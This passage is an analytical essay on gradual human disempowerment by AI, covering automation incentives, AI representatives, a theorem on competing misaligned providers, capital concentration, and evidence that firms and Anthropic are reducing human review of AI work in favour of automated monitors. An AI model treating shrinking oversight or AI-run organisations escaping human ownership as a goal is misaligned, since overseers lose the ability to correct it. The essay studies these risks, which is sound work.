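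*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a similar objection about automation. When a company replaces workers, those workers buy less, and most of the lost sales fall on other companies. Suppose there are ten equal companies, and each one that automates saves $100 but reduces the group's profits by $300, spread evenly across all ten. The company that automates bears only $30 of that loss, so it gains $70. If all ten automate, each saves $100 but loses $300. They would all be better off with a pact not to automate, but each would do best if the other nine signed and it didn't. *The AI Layoff Trap* concludes that the companies would keep automating even if negotiation cost nothing, because each would still have an incentive to automate.

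Coasean bargaining therefore looks most promising for disputes between a few identifiable parties who can enforce a contract, such as an illustrator and an AI company. It would be much harder to use against competitive pressure across an entire economy, because nearly everyone would have to join the agreement and those who broke it would have to be punished.

### Separating deliberation from competition

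Christiano suggested another use for AI representatives in a 2021 essay, *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. He uses "deliberation" to mean people working out what they want by thinking, learning and arguing with one another, and "competition" to include making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He worries that competition spoils deliberation, because people under pressure adopt whatever beliefs and habits help them win.

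One remedy, pausing competition, would require everyone to stop together, and even ordinary economic growth could give somebody an advantage. Christiano prefers to let AI systems do the competing while people take their time. For example, a religious order might own valuable land and need 50 years to agree on what to do with it. Today, its members might have to learn to think like property developers just to keep the land. If an AI representative managed the estate, they could keep debating theology and still have the resources when they finished.

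The order has no final goal to give its representative yet, so it needs influence that it could use for many different goals. In the meantime, its members would also need to be safe from violence and from AI systems that tried to settle their argument by manipulating them.

### A theorem about competing providers

All these proposals assume that people can obtain AI systems aligned with them. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where every available system is misaligned. It proves that a user can still do almost as well as she would with a perfectly aligned system if the competing systems' biases roughly cancel out.

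In their model, a user has to choose an action without knowing some important fact about the world, and AI systems can tell her more about it. She and each provider have a score, called a utility, for every combination of action and fact. The main condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' utilities comes close to hers. In symbols, with *u* for her utility and *U₁* to *Uₖ* for those of *k* providers, there must be weights *w₁* to *wₖ*, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

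|*w₁U₁* + … + *wₖUₖ* + *c* − *u*| ≤ *ε*

for every action and every fact. The number *ε* measures how far the best mix is from what she wants. The user doesn't need to know the weights. If the condition holds, and she uses whichever system serves her best, she gets at least what a perfectly aligned system would give her, minus 2*ε*. This is true in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no provider could do better by changing its own system while the others kept theirs.

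Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor whose AI systems come from drug companies. Suppose two companies, Acorn and Birch, each sell one drug, and every patient needs one or the other. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. The scores here are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the patient gets | Doctor | Acorn | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
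| Acorn's drug, and it is the right one | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Acorn's drug, and it is the wrong one | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Birch's drug, and it is the right one | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Birch's drug, and it is the wrong one | 30 | 10 | 50 |

Both companies would rather sell the wrong drug than see the patient get the right one from a competitor. But the average of their scores equals the doctor's score in every row, so a mix with weights of one half has an *ε* of zero.

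Suppose Acorn's drug is right for 60 percent of patients. If Acorn had the only AI system, the system would recommend Acorn's drug to everyone. The doctor would follow the advice because she would have no better information, and she would average 48 points. Acorn would average 68, compared with 64 if its system were honest.

Birch would average only 28 points here. If it offered an honest system, the doctor would switch, her average would rise to 60, and Birch's would double to 56. Birch might do even better with a slightly biased system, but Acorn could then win the doctor back with a more honest one. As long as she gets less than 60, the companies' scores also average less than 60, so at least one company would gain by offering an honest system. The bidding can therefore stop only when she gets 60.

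The result changes if the companies share a bias. Suppose some patients need no drug, and each company gains 20 points whenever the doctor prescribes anything. Acorn's and Birch's preferences for their own products still cancel, but their shared preference for prescribing does not. The constant *c* can offset half the 20 points, which leaves *ε* at 10 and lowers the guarantee by 20. Since only 30 points separate the right drug from the wrong one, the weaker guarantee would allow a great deal of needless prescribing.

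The guarantee depends on several further assumptions:

- The providers all have the same information, and any of them could offer a system as helpful as a perfectly aligned one.
- They fix how their systems will respond before the user decides how to use them, and don't change it afterwards.
- She knows how each system responds, tests them all, and then uses only the best one.
- She and the providers start from the same probabilities, and she draws the correct conclusions from what she learns and acts on them.
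- The providers have reached an equilibrium, and each acts alone, so they don't collude.
- They care about what she does even if she uses a competitor's system, and gain nothing merely from being chosen.
- There is one user, or many users who all want the same thing.

Two other versions of the theorem let her consult all the systems together. One requires that a perfectly aligned system could lead her to the best action. The other allows her to make mistakes, as long as she is more likely to choose better options. It requires her to report her beliefs honestly, and her information and the systems' must overlap enough that learning one makes the other less useful. Its guarantee is weaker, with extra losses for her mistakes and for the limited length of the conversations.

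Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of biased systems can match a user's opinions more closely than any one of them does. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its answers as the user's opinions, then rewrote its instructions 100 times to create imperfect copies. The best weighted mix of the copies had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single copy. When the target was real people's film ratings, the reduction was 71 to 75 percent. A simple average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single system. They also simulated competition among up to six providers, and the user never did worse than the theorem predicted. Adding a second provider usually helped her considerably.

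These experiments support the main condition only for opinions about films, ethics and survey questions, where no provider had money at stake. Collina and colleagues also show that the condition will probably hold if many developers try to match the user's wishes and their errors are independent. But with ten possible actions and ten possible facts, their formula requires 415 developers for 95 percent confidence in an *ε* of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer may be enough, but the market has only a handful of leading developers, and their errors are probably similar because they train on similar material.

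More important for the dispute about delegation, the user in the theorem makes the final decision herself. The providers compete to advise her but don't act on her behalf. The theorem therefore does not show that she would keep her share of wealth or votes against people who had delegated more, even if she got excellent advice. It also assumes her wishes are fixed, so it doesn't cover systems that change what she wants, and it leaves out users whose wishes conflict with each other and anyone else her choices might harm. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised and regard it as a first step. They do show that competition can make AI systems more faithful to people, so more competition doesn't always mean less human influence.

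### What the case requires

The case for AI representatives holds for the saver with the pension only if she can get a system that follows her wishes accurately, even when she isn't checking on it. Those wishes include keeping the power to change her mind.

An AI representative also has to compete as well as the systems it faces. The symmetry between the 100 groups disappears if being aligned with a person makes a system noticeably slower or poorer, or if companies and states can buy much better ones.

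Finally, she has to be able to get such a system. Suppose only ten of Christiano's 99 human groups had AI representatives as good as the unaligned AI, and the other 89 fell behind until they had almost no influence. The ten groups and the AI would then hold equal shares of the future. Humans would still have about 91 percent of all influence, but nearly nine in ten people would have almost none.

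## The case that a few people would keep control and most would lose it

If AI systems do what their owners want, Tom Davidson expects something close to a world in which ten groups keep their influence and 89 lose it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he says he finds gradual disempowerment much more convincing when he imagines it happening to most people but not to those who own capital and control AI. The owners would only have to let markets and culture take their course.

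Davidson doubts that the process would also disempower the owners. Like Carl Shulman, he thinks aligned AI advisers would warn the people in charge, who he says number only a few dozen across the leading AI companies and dominant states. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He made this guess after a couple of days on the subject and gave no calculation.

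One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that people at the top might knowingly give their power away. Someone might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting her AI do as it pleased with everything she owned afterwards. The more people took such deals, the harder the others would have to compete in the meantime. A few people could then hold power for a while before no human held it. Davidson's view also assumes that leaders could cooperate, and that their AI systems would obey them rather than the organisations they head.

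### Where the money goes when wages stop

The case for concentrated control starts with Davidson's point that the income workers lose would go to the owners of capital, who are people, and that competition between copies could keep AI systems poor. Suppose an AI lawyer costs $2 an hour to run and charges $10. Anyone with a spare chip can start another copy and charge $9, and the price keeps falling until it is close to $2. AI lawyers would then spend nearly all their income on renting computers, so they could do most of the world's legal work and still own almost nothing.

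David Duvenaud objected that the same reasoning would show that corporations can never grow, since competition should push their revenue down to their expenses. But some corporations earn more than they spend, invest the difference, and get further ahead because their size lets them charge less or makes them more useful to customers. He expects some AI systems to do the same. Suppose AI-run organisations started with a thousandth of what people own, and their wealth grew by 25 percent a year while people's grew by 20 percent. The organisations would catch up after about 170 years, or about 45 if their wealth grew by 40 percent a year.

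Davidson conceded that AI systems' pay probably wouldn't fall to their running costs, though he thought it might come close. But somebody also has to own the surplus. If people hold the shares in an AI-run company, its profits make them richer, and Duvenaud's objection becomes another reason to expect concentration. It is a reason to expect everybody's disempowerment only if such companies own themselves or their shareholders can no longer get the money out. Davidson would want every such company to ultimately have a human owner, unless there were strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned.

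Statistics on inequality might not show which of these was happening. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes an economy in which AI systems keep their earnings and buy their own robots and chips. In that economy, inequality among people might rise at first and then fall, while people's share of the whole economy shrank towards zero.

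### A household and an owner

Suppose a household earns $60,000 a year in wages and has $50,000 in savings, while an owner lives off $10 million in investments. Investments return 5 percent a year at first. Then AI takes over all paid work, wages vanish, and returns rise to 20 percent.

| | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|
| Household | $60,000 in wages + $2,500 in returns = $62,500 | $10,000 in returns |
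| Owner | $500,000 in returns | $2,000,000 in returns |
| Owner's income divided by the household's | 8 | 200 |

Although the household's savings earn four times as much as before, its income falls by 84 percent. The household would have needed more than $400,000 in savings for its income to rise. The owner was already 200 times as rich as the household, but her income was only eight times as large while the household had wages.

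The gap in wealth then starts to grow too. If the owner keeps spending $500,000 a year, she has about $49 million after ten years. The household can keep its $50,000 only by living on $10,000 a year. If it spends $30,000 a year, the money runs out in the third year.

A perfectly faithful AI representative would not change these figures. Even if the household's system earned the same 20 percent on its investments as the owner's, the household would still have a 200th of her income. Christiano argues that copying strategies would let people keep the share of resources they start with, but many people start with little except their ability to work.

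The household's loss might be only relative, if automation made goods so cheap that $10,000 bought a comfortable life. But the example assumes that all the household's savings earn 20 percent, which is optimistic. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel point out in their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. An ordinary family house doesn't help make chips or robots, so its owners would gain little from the boom.

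About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all or owe more than they own, and 42 percent held no shares in 2022. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The highest income figure on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that the figure for income could settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. They expect the rich to save more and earn better returns than other people, which would push the figure higher.

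### Would wages really vanish?

In the past, accumulating capital has tended to raise wages, and capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20 and 40 percent. Extra hammers are of little use without more people to swing them, so as hammers become plentiful, each one is worth less and labor is worth more. Trammell and Patel think this would stop happening once robots could swing the hammers.

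Growiec and colleagues set out the condition in a simple model:

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*))

In one economic model, output requires physical capital, such as chips and robots, and instructions for using it, which come from human mental work and AI software. As long as some essential tasks need people, human work is the bottleneck and keeps a substantial share of income in the long run, however good software gets at everything else. If AI can do every essential task, labour's share of income tends to zero. Software's share does too, because companies can copy software onto every chip they have but must build each chip and robot. Nearly all income then goes to whoever owns the hardware.

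The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, regards labour's share of income falling to zero as an extreme case, because it requires either that machines can replace people perfectly in everything or that capital grows faster than labour forever. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because chips lose their value sooner and investors will buy new ones only if the return covers that loss. He thinks capital's share could rise to 60 or 70 percent but no further.

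Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, if total income grows enough. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that further automation should raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, even as it lowers labour's share. They attribute 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to a falling labour share.

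The household's 84 percent loss therefore depends on nearly complete automation. It is hard to tell from existing data how far income has already shifted from workers to the owners of machines. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites work by the economist Rognlie that attributes much of the measured rise in capital's share of income to housing and to companies raising prices further above their costs, rather than to productive machines.

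### Shares, taxes and compulsory accounts

Suppose 20 households like the one in the example share a village with the owner. Before automation, the village earns $1.75 million a year, 31 percent of it from capital. Afterwards it earns $2.2 million, but each of the 20 households is much poorer. A 50 percent tax on investment income, shared equally among everyone, including the owner, would lift each household to about $57,400. The owner would still have over $1 million a year, twice what she had before. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy where a monopoly makes the AI and derives a schedule of redistribution that doesn't reduce growth. An economy like this has enough money to protect the households if the government can collect it.

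The village could also share out the capital itself. If half of the owner's fortune went to the households, each would have $300,000 and receive $60,000 a year. Growiec and colleagues call such broad ownership universal basic capital. One proposal would make large companies hand over some shares to a public fund, which would give everyone an equal stake. Trading in these stakes would have to be restricted, or ownership would soon concentrate again. Growiec and colleagues prefer this to taxing the owner and paying everybody an income, because that would leave her with her $10 million and a reason to hide it, move it abroad, or lobby for smaller payments. They expect a tax on the use of AI software to help at first but lose its effect as the software's share of income shrinks.

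A tax on capital would support the household after its wages vanished, but Albrecht argues that it hurts workers while they still have jobs, because less investment means less equipment for them to use and lower wages.

Investors can also leave. Trammell and Patel note that they don't have to ship their factories abroad, because they can build the next ones somewhere else. Suppose two countries start with equal capital, one raises its taxes, and investors put all their returns into the other. With a 5 percent return, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about eight years. With a 20 percent return, this takes a little over two years. So a high tax would probably need an international agreement.

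Davidson suggests compulsory investment accounts. The state would tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them to invest it, and let them withdraw only the interest. People would then have an income that did not depend on new redistribution every year. The limit on withdrawals would also keep the household from running out of money in the third year.

Duvenaud doubted that ordinary savers would get the best returns. He told Davidson that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. *Private Capital Markets and Inequality* gives some evidence that such barriers matter. Wealthy Americans' share of the money that young companies raise tripled between 2004 and 2022, and they earned more on these investments than the stock market returned, which appears to have widened the gap between their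 incomes and other people's. If the owner earned 25 percent a year in private markets while the household earned 20 percent, and both reinvested everything, the owner would go from 200 times as rich as the household to about 450 times as rich in 20 years.

A participant in the same discussion answered that these barriers keep out AI systems at least as much as people. If so, they strengthen the case that a few people would hold the wealth, but not the case that AI systems would. Governments could also lower the barriers. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for companies to sell shares to the public and for small savers to pool their money.

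Owning a stake in the economy doesn't guarantee receiving the profits, and people could not live on shares in companies that never paid out. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) assumes in its main model that only 45 percent of the gains from automation reach a country's households through what they own. Companies may keep the rest, or it may go to managers, suppliers or foreign investors. The 45 percent figure is not a measurement.

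The most serious objection is that people's property may not be secure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, points out that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that everyone will respect property claims of any size forever. Davidson asked why this should matter more than it does now, since property already depends on the state to enforce it. Duvenaud answered that wages limit the damage from losing property. If the household lost its $50,000 today, it could replace the money in a little over eight years by saving a tenth of its wages. Without wages, it would have nothing to save from. Compulsory accounts protect people from their own overspending, but they also make people's whole income depend on a government that could change the rules.

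### Why a state might serve its people less

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine start from the same idea as Kulveit and colleagues, that governments serve people partly because they need them, and apply it to public spending. A government that builds schools gets back some of the cost when the pupils grow up and pay taxes. If AI did all the work, parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have lost a financial reason to pay for them.

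The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine think that a government funded by oil has little to gain from educating its people, and that one funded by taxes on AI companies would have even less. The oil-funded government still needs some people to pump the oil, but AI could eventually replace workers, soldiers and officials. They suggest tracking the sources of government revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

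Resource wealth has had very different results under different rulers. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both autocracies earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in severe poverty while the president's circle kept the money. To explain the difference, Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats such as Oman's build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

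Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because it could spot nearly every plot, send drones against the rebels, and take back any concession once the danger had passed. Trammell and Patel are less pessimistic. They argue that people whose work nobody needs can still have power if they are able to do damage, and that AI may put more destructive weapons in more hands. They hope a society could find a way to keep that kind of power widely shared without devastating the world, but they don't say how, and the weapons they mention include engineered viruses. They also think that, while democracy lasts, voters would find redistribution easier than they do now, because the state would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reason to work hard.

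The better counterexamples are democracies. Raw materials made up 66 percent of Botswana's exports and 62 percent of Norway's in 2010, compared with 50 percent of Russia's, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). *Resource Curse Revisited* (Stevens, Lahn and Kooroshy, 2015) maintains that the curse has not lifted, but reports that critics cite Botswana, Chile and Malaysia as countries that escaped it and complain that the research relies on small samples. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for comparing them to show much.

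Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the resource curse through good government, but think few countries could do the same. Norway had a stable democracy and honest officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. This is more encouraging for today's democracies than Drago and Laine's argument suggests, since these countries would also have working elections before the AI money arrived. But Norway's government has always needed Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, so its history can't show whether elections would still constrain a government that didn't need people for this work. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. At a return of 20 percent, it could pay every Norwegian $60,000 a year, as much as the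 household in the example used to earn, but only for as long as the government chose to pay it out.

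## Does competition make people give up oversight?

The argument that competition would disempower people starts with three claims about ordinary firms: that they adopt AI, that they then check its decisions less, and that those that keep checking lose business to those that stop. Each claim could be true without the next. A firm could adopt AI and still review all the AI's decisions, or it could stop reviewing them and lose more money from mistakes than it saved on reviewers.

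### How many firms use AI agents

Programmers have gone furthest in handing work to AI. Coding agents are AI systems that can write a whole change to a program from a short description. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues looked for traces of these agents in 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Between 22 and 29 percent of the projects appeared to use them, although the tools were only a few months old. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agents were already ubiquitous in its sample of new projects and had built a large proportion of them almost alone.

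Other kinds of work have changed more slowly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 40 percent of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12 percent of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI at all, and the share that do rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months.

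If agents gave firms a decisive advantage, their use among smaller organisations should be rising, because those without agents would either adopt them or close. Use was flat for a year, which is too short a period to rule out such an advantage, but smaller organisations don't seem to be rushing to adopt agents. The rewards haven't been obvious either. McKinsey, quoted in TechRadar's *Well it's about time*, thinks that organisations' conviction in AI is growing faster than the financial returns they can trace to it.

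### More code, but not much more software

Programming shows why returns might lag even where adoption is high. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work unattended, saved 180 percent more changes to their code. But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that other people can install.

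The gains shrank again when the software reached the public. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could have benefited more. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) similarly cautions that the surge in public coding activity does not show how much more usable software people produced.

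Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other, and 0.25 is low. In the standard formula that economists use for such cases, with *A* for AI output, *H* for human effort and equal weights (chosen here for simplicity), final output is

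*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. If people keep doing the same amount of work, doubling the AI's output raises *Y* by 21 percent, and even a far larger increase never raises *Y* by more than 26 percent.

This estimate can support either side. It means that the finished product still depends heavily on people, so a firm that fired them would produce very little. It also means that a firm with plenty of AI would gain little from adding more, but a lot from getting around the human stages. An AI system that could review code as well as a person would be worth more to such a firm than one that wrote code ten times as fast. So the pressure to give up human oversight should grow as AI gets better at everything else.

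### What happened to review at one company

The most detailed evidence on review comes from an unnamed software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally inspect before it is merged into the product.

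*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. It compares the change in each developer's monthly output after they began using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This removes the effects of anything that affected everyone at once, such as a holiday or a new company policy.

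The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, and He and colleagues cautiously estimate that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. They can't be sure of the size of the effect, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The added pull requests were larger than the old ones, so developers hadn't met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

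The number of people reviewing code grew by half while the number of pull requests tripled. The company coped mostly by handing review to AI as well.

| Share of pull requests | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated system | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

People reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests, but more than twice as many in total. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the company later had about 310. People reviewed 89 of the original 100 and about 211 of the 310, so the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Reviews also became less thorough. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

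Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and soon after merging AI-written code, they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss slow damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands any more. AI-written changes were as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. Reviewers seem to have run out of time to review code in general, rather than decided to trust the AI's code.

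He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case for AI, with unlimited budgets for the tools and many new projects, so other firms may change less. The study also can't show that competition caused the change. An executive set the target, and nobody recorded whether customers would have left if it had been lower. Individual workers do face pressure to adopt AI. He and colleagues mention that Shopify expects every employee to use AI effectively, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who would not use the tools. But neither company's policy required anyone to stop checking the results.

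### Approving each step, or watching from further away

Data from Anthropic's customers point the same way. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users turned this off entirely in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among people with 750 or more sessions, the share was over 40 percent, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Anthropic interprets this as trust building steadily, but adds that some of the rise may only reflect people adjusting the settings as they get to know the product, according to the text reproduced as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

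The same study found that the longest one in a thousand stretches of unattended work nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, so most people were still nearby. Anthropic thinks its users give the models less freedom than the models could handle. One would expect the opposite if rivals were forcing users to give up oversight as fast as possible.

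Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more than people who use its chat service. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77 percent of these business uses as automation, meaning that the customer hands over a task instead of working through it with the system, compared with about 50 percent of uses on the chat service. By Anthropic's January 2026 report, more collaborative uses had grown to just over half of chat conversations, while automation still dominated among businesses. These figures don't measure whether a person later checks what the system did.

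Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its own research it delegates to AI. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work, the system completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, but had not reached AL5 in any area. Anthropic produced these figures by having its own models rate internal messages and documents, and nobody outside the company has confirmed that human raters would reach a similar result.

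In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor examined each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A second automated system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. After further automated review, about 50 of those reached a person. People could still change the rules and stop the agents, but they depended on AI systems to identify when they should.

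Anthropic has sped up its research without taking people out of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent almost three months examining the company's data and interviewing its staff. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. But researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant and that its fully autonomous contributions mattered less, though there were signs that this might soon change.

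Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify. He said that publishing the details would help others go faster. If METR is right, though, a company can get a large advantage from AI while people still make the most important contributions. A rival that removed people entirely might gain little more today, and could do worse. But human code review has already become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so the company has a reason to keep looking for ways around it.

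### Chess, where human help stopped helping

People, machines and teams of both have already competed at chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They beat grandmasters who also had computers, because they were better at deciding which program to trust and which positions to explore further.

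For some years, a person with a chess program was stronger than the program alone. That advantage faded during the 2010s as the programs improved. No single match shows when it ended, partly because there were few tournaments for such teams. The best remaining evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days to consider a move and may use any program. Nearly all games at the top level now end in draws. A player who overrules the program seldom finds a better move and may well choose a worse one.

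People therefore kept a useful role in chess for more than a decade after a machine beat the best human player. If other work followed the same course, firms could profitably keep people in decisions for years after AI overtook them, but not indefinitely. But chess suits machines unusually well. The rules are complete, a program can play millions of practice games in which mistakes do no harm, and the goal never changes, whereas an insurer's customers can change their minds about what counts as fair treatment.

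Professional players did not disappear either. Tournament organisers banned computer help, and spectators kept watching people even though software on a phone would beat them every game. So people can keep roles in which machines make better decisions if customers want a person or the rules exclude machines.

### Trading, where people moved from decisions to limits

Share trading is closer to the businesses Kulveit and Critch worry about, because speed earns money. Until the 1990s, people made most trades on exchange floors or by phone. Computers now place orders in thousandths of a second or less. If a firm asked a person to approve each order, the price would be gone before that person had read it. So for this kind of trading, it is true that firms must remove people from individual decisions or lose business.

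People did keep a different kind of control. They decide how much money a trading program may risk, how large its orders may be and how far a price may move before it has to stop, and they can switch it off. Exchanges set limits as well. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. An automatic safeguard helped end the fall by halting trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Nobody had time to make a decision in those five seconds, but people had decided in advance that trading should pause if prices behaved that way.

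Regulators then made some of these controls compulsory. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that requires brokers to have systems that reject orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like errors. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them, and brokers that insisted on checks were slower. Because the rule applied to every broker, careful brokers no longer lost customers to faster ones that skipped the checks.

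The market can punish a company for too little oversight, as it did Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares. On 1 August 2012, Knight began using new software without updating one of its servers. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the faulty system sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that the company lacked adequate controls to prevent this. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but these were not set up as alerts and nobody acted on them. By the end of the year, Knight had agreed to merge with a rival.

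Limits work well in trading because firms can measure losses in money within minutes. A firm can set a program to stop once it has lost $1 million. Limits are much harder to write for an AI system that runs a company's hiring or advises a minister, where the harm may take years to appear and people may disagree about whether it is harm. The trading case supports the idea that people can keep oversight after they stop making individual decisions, but only for aims they can express as a number and measure soon enough to act.

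### Do firms that keep reviewing lose out?

Evidence suggests that firms are adopting AI, though unevenly and with software far ahead. There is also reasonable evidence that they review less of what AI does, but most of it comes from programming, and much of it from one company and one AI developer. Outside high-speed trading, there is no evidence yet that firms lose business by keeping up human review. Neither He and colleagues nor Demirer and colleagues compared how firms that kept their reviewers fared with how other firms did.

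To find out, researchers would have to follow a few hundred firms in the same industry for years and record what share of AI decisions a person checked at each firm, how often the checker changed something, what mistakes cost, and whether the firm grew, shrank or closed. All the firms would have to use AI. Otherwise a firm that failed because it had no AI would look like one that failed because it had too much oversight.

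Even then, profitable firms might keep more reviewers just because they could afford them, which would make review look better for business than it is. A change in the law could help researchers isolate the effect of review on business. If one state required insurers to have a person check every rejected claim and a neighbouring state didn't, they could see whether insurers bound by the rule lost customers to those that weren't.

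The study would also have to last long enough to observe rare disasters. Suppose dropping review saves an insurer 3 percent of its annual costs but adds a 2 percent chance each year of a disaster that costs as much as two years of running the company. The disasters would cost an average of 4 percent of annual costs each year, so dropping review would lose money on average. Yet of 100 insurers that dropped review, about 98 would finish the first year with lower costs than their careful rivals, and about 82 would still have had no disaster after ten years. A careful insurer could lose its customers to those 82 long before enough disasters had happened to show that keeping review was cheaper.

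## How accurate must AI representation be to survive competition?

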